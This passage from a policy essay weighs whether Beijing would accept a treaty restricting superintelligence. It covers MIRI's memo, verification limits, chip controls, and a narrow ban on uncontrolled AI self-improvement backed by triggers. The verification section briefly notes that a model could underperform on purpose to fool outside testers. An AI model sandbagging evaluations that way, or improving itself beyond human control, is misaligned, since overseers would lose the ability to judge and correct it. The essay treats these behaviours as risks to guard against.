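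MIRI answers all such objections by arguing that a big enough danger changes the calculation. MIRI's *The Coalition* lists enemies who joined forces against a common threat, including China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan in the 1930s. Beijing would know the example, but that threat was already visible, with Japanese troops on Chinese soil. Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions in stages. Beijing could accept the early stages before deciding whether to accept a ban.

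### What MIRI's memo of Chinese statements can support

MIRI's July 2026 memo collects promising Chinese statements and presents them as demonstrating a desire to coordinate on the problem of AI. They are good evidence of that desire, but the memo does not claim they show that Beijing would sign a treaty.

Seven of the memo's twelve entries quote or describe Chinese leaders, diplomats or documents that the government issued or signed. They include Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which China, the United States and others agreed that international cooperation was the best way to deal with many AI risks. Together, the seven entries indicate that Beijing wants international rules, human control and warning systems. None mentions banning a class of AI or requiring developers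 to stop if a test produces a particular result. Zhang Jun comes closest, but he asked only for the ability to press a "stop button".

Zeng Yi's signature on the 2023 letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments is the only entry that clearly concerns a halt, and Zeng signed as a scientist. The entries from Zeng and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua show that people with some access to officials worry about extinction, and the memo rightly treats this as encouraging.

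The memo also collects only statements that suggest China is open to AI governance. It quotes the Action Plan's call for a safety governance framework but none of its points about building data centres faster. It dates China's willingness to engage to 2017 and cites that year's national AI plan, whose best-known goal was to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. An opponent could fill three pages with Chinese statements about speeding up AI development. Neither list would show which goal the leadership would give up if it had to choose.

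### Verification, chip controls and reciprocity

Chinese writers discuss checking models more than checking data centres. Cai argues that cooperation should not require either side to open its most sensitive technology, a limit that would shape any agreement. Cai thinks the two sides are unlikely to cooperate soon on core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips or military uses. Common ways of evaluating models and notifying each other of serious failures are more realistic. Sensitive biological data should stay in its home country, but the two sides could develop shared standards for judging whether a model has dangerous biological skills.

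This limit would rule out most of MIRI's draft, which depends on tracking chips and letting inspectors near them. A trigger is easier to reconcile with the limit, but not fully. If each country tests its own models by a common method, the other has to trust the result. If foreign testers may only send questions and read the answers, a model that underperforms on purpose could fool them. To rule that out, they would want to retrain the model or examine its inner workings, and any company would be reluctant to let a rival country do that. A trigger strong enough to stop training would therefore need more openness than Cai offers.

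The Chinese scientists who signed the Venice statement would go further than Cai, adding declared training runs and perhaps checks built into chips. But they were writing about what verification would require, whereas Cai was describing what the two governments might tolerate in the near future.

Reciprocity would be an issue even in a modest testing scheme. American testers can download and study Kimi, while Chinese testers can reach the best American models only through the access that their developers sell. Beijing could fairly ask for equal access before agreeing that either side's test results should stop anyone's work.

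Xiao Qian's reason for starting with notification is that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack. A prompt warning would help both countries, whichever was ahead, so notification is much easier to accept than a limit on training, which helps one side more than the other.

Chip controls are a more immediate obstacle. In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown along with a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. China's Ministry of Commerce criticised the essay, a reaction summed up in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Some analysts already regard the export controls as a slowdown that has been imposed on China alone for years, with nothing given in return.

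Beijing's suspicion of a proposal's sponsor may matter more than the proposal's design. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts in Global Times who think Americans who want to slow down and Americans who reject any moratorium share the aim of containing China. House Speaker Mike Johnson lent support to this view when he said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. If both American positions count as containment, any proposal from Washington would too, whether it was a ban or a trigger. Beijing might be more receptive to the same text if Chinese scientists helped write it and a UN body proposed it.

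### A narrow ban with triggers inside it

Beijing might find a combination easier to accept than either design alone. The two governments could prohibit one thing, AI that improves itself or builds its successors without effective human control, and use triggers to tell when a developer was getting close. One version, with invented figures, might look like this:

1. From the first day, no developer may let an AI system design, train and put into service its own successor unless people approve each stage.
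2. When a developer's AI can complete half of an agreed set of research tasks without help, the developer informs both governments, and outside evaluators review its next training run.
3. When the AI can complete the whole cycle without help in a controlled trial, and the new model is better than the old one, that developer trains no further successor until the evaluators approve new safeguards.

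The rule would leave most AI development alone, and each developer would stop only when its own work reached the line, as under a ceiling. It would also protect whichever country was behind. Suppose self-improvement made the American developer four times as fast for three months while the Chinese developer kept its old pace. The American developer would make twelve months' worth of progress and the Chinese developer three, so a three-month gap would become a twelve-month gap. The country that is behind has more to fear from a rival's runaway progress than from ordinary competition, and this is the only respect in which an immediate ban could favour China.

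There is also more agreement on this subject than on most others. TC260, the signatories of the Beijing red lines, Gao and Amodei have all raised some version of the problem, though they don't all ask for the same thing. Amodei's limit would apply to progress that people supervise, which the Beijing red line would allow.

The effect would depend mostly on how the text defines "uncontrolled", and companies would resist a strict definition. An engineer who approves forty of an AI system's proposals an hour has formally approved each stage but controls very little, so the text would need to say how much time and information the approver must have. Chinese companies would also have to give something up, since Z.ai wants its next model to train itself fully. And if Xue Lan is right that developers may get no notice, the early warning in step 2 would have to come well before the danger.

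Enforcement inside China is another weak point. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines the Narrow Path, a plan that combines restrictions on superintelligence and self-improvement with licences from national regulators. The plan needs regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", and the post uses Chinese cases from technology, finance and energy to show how enforcement can fail without it. The objection is a good one, although political control can also help enforcement, because the Politburo could probably stop a training run faster than an independent agency could. But if the Politburo wanted the run to continue, a regulator would be unable to tell Washington.

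The two governments could begin with the incident channel that Xi and Trump announced in September. According to Kanchwala, Gong Ke said in Hong Kong that they should put it into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. They could include unapproved self-improvement loops among the reportable incidents before agreeing on any duty to stop them. Progress seems slow, however. The channel's current status is unclear, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen in November.
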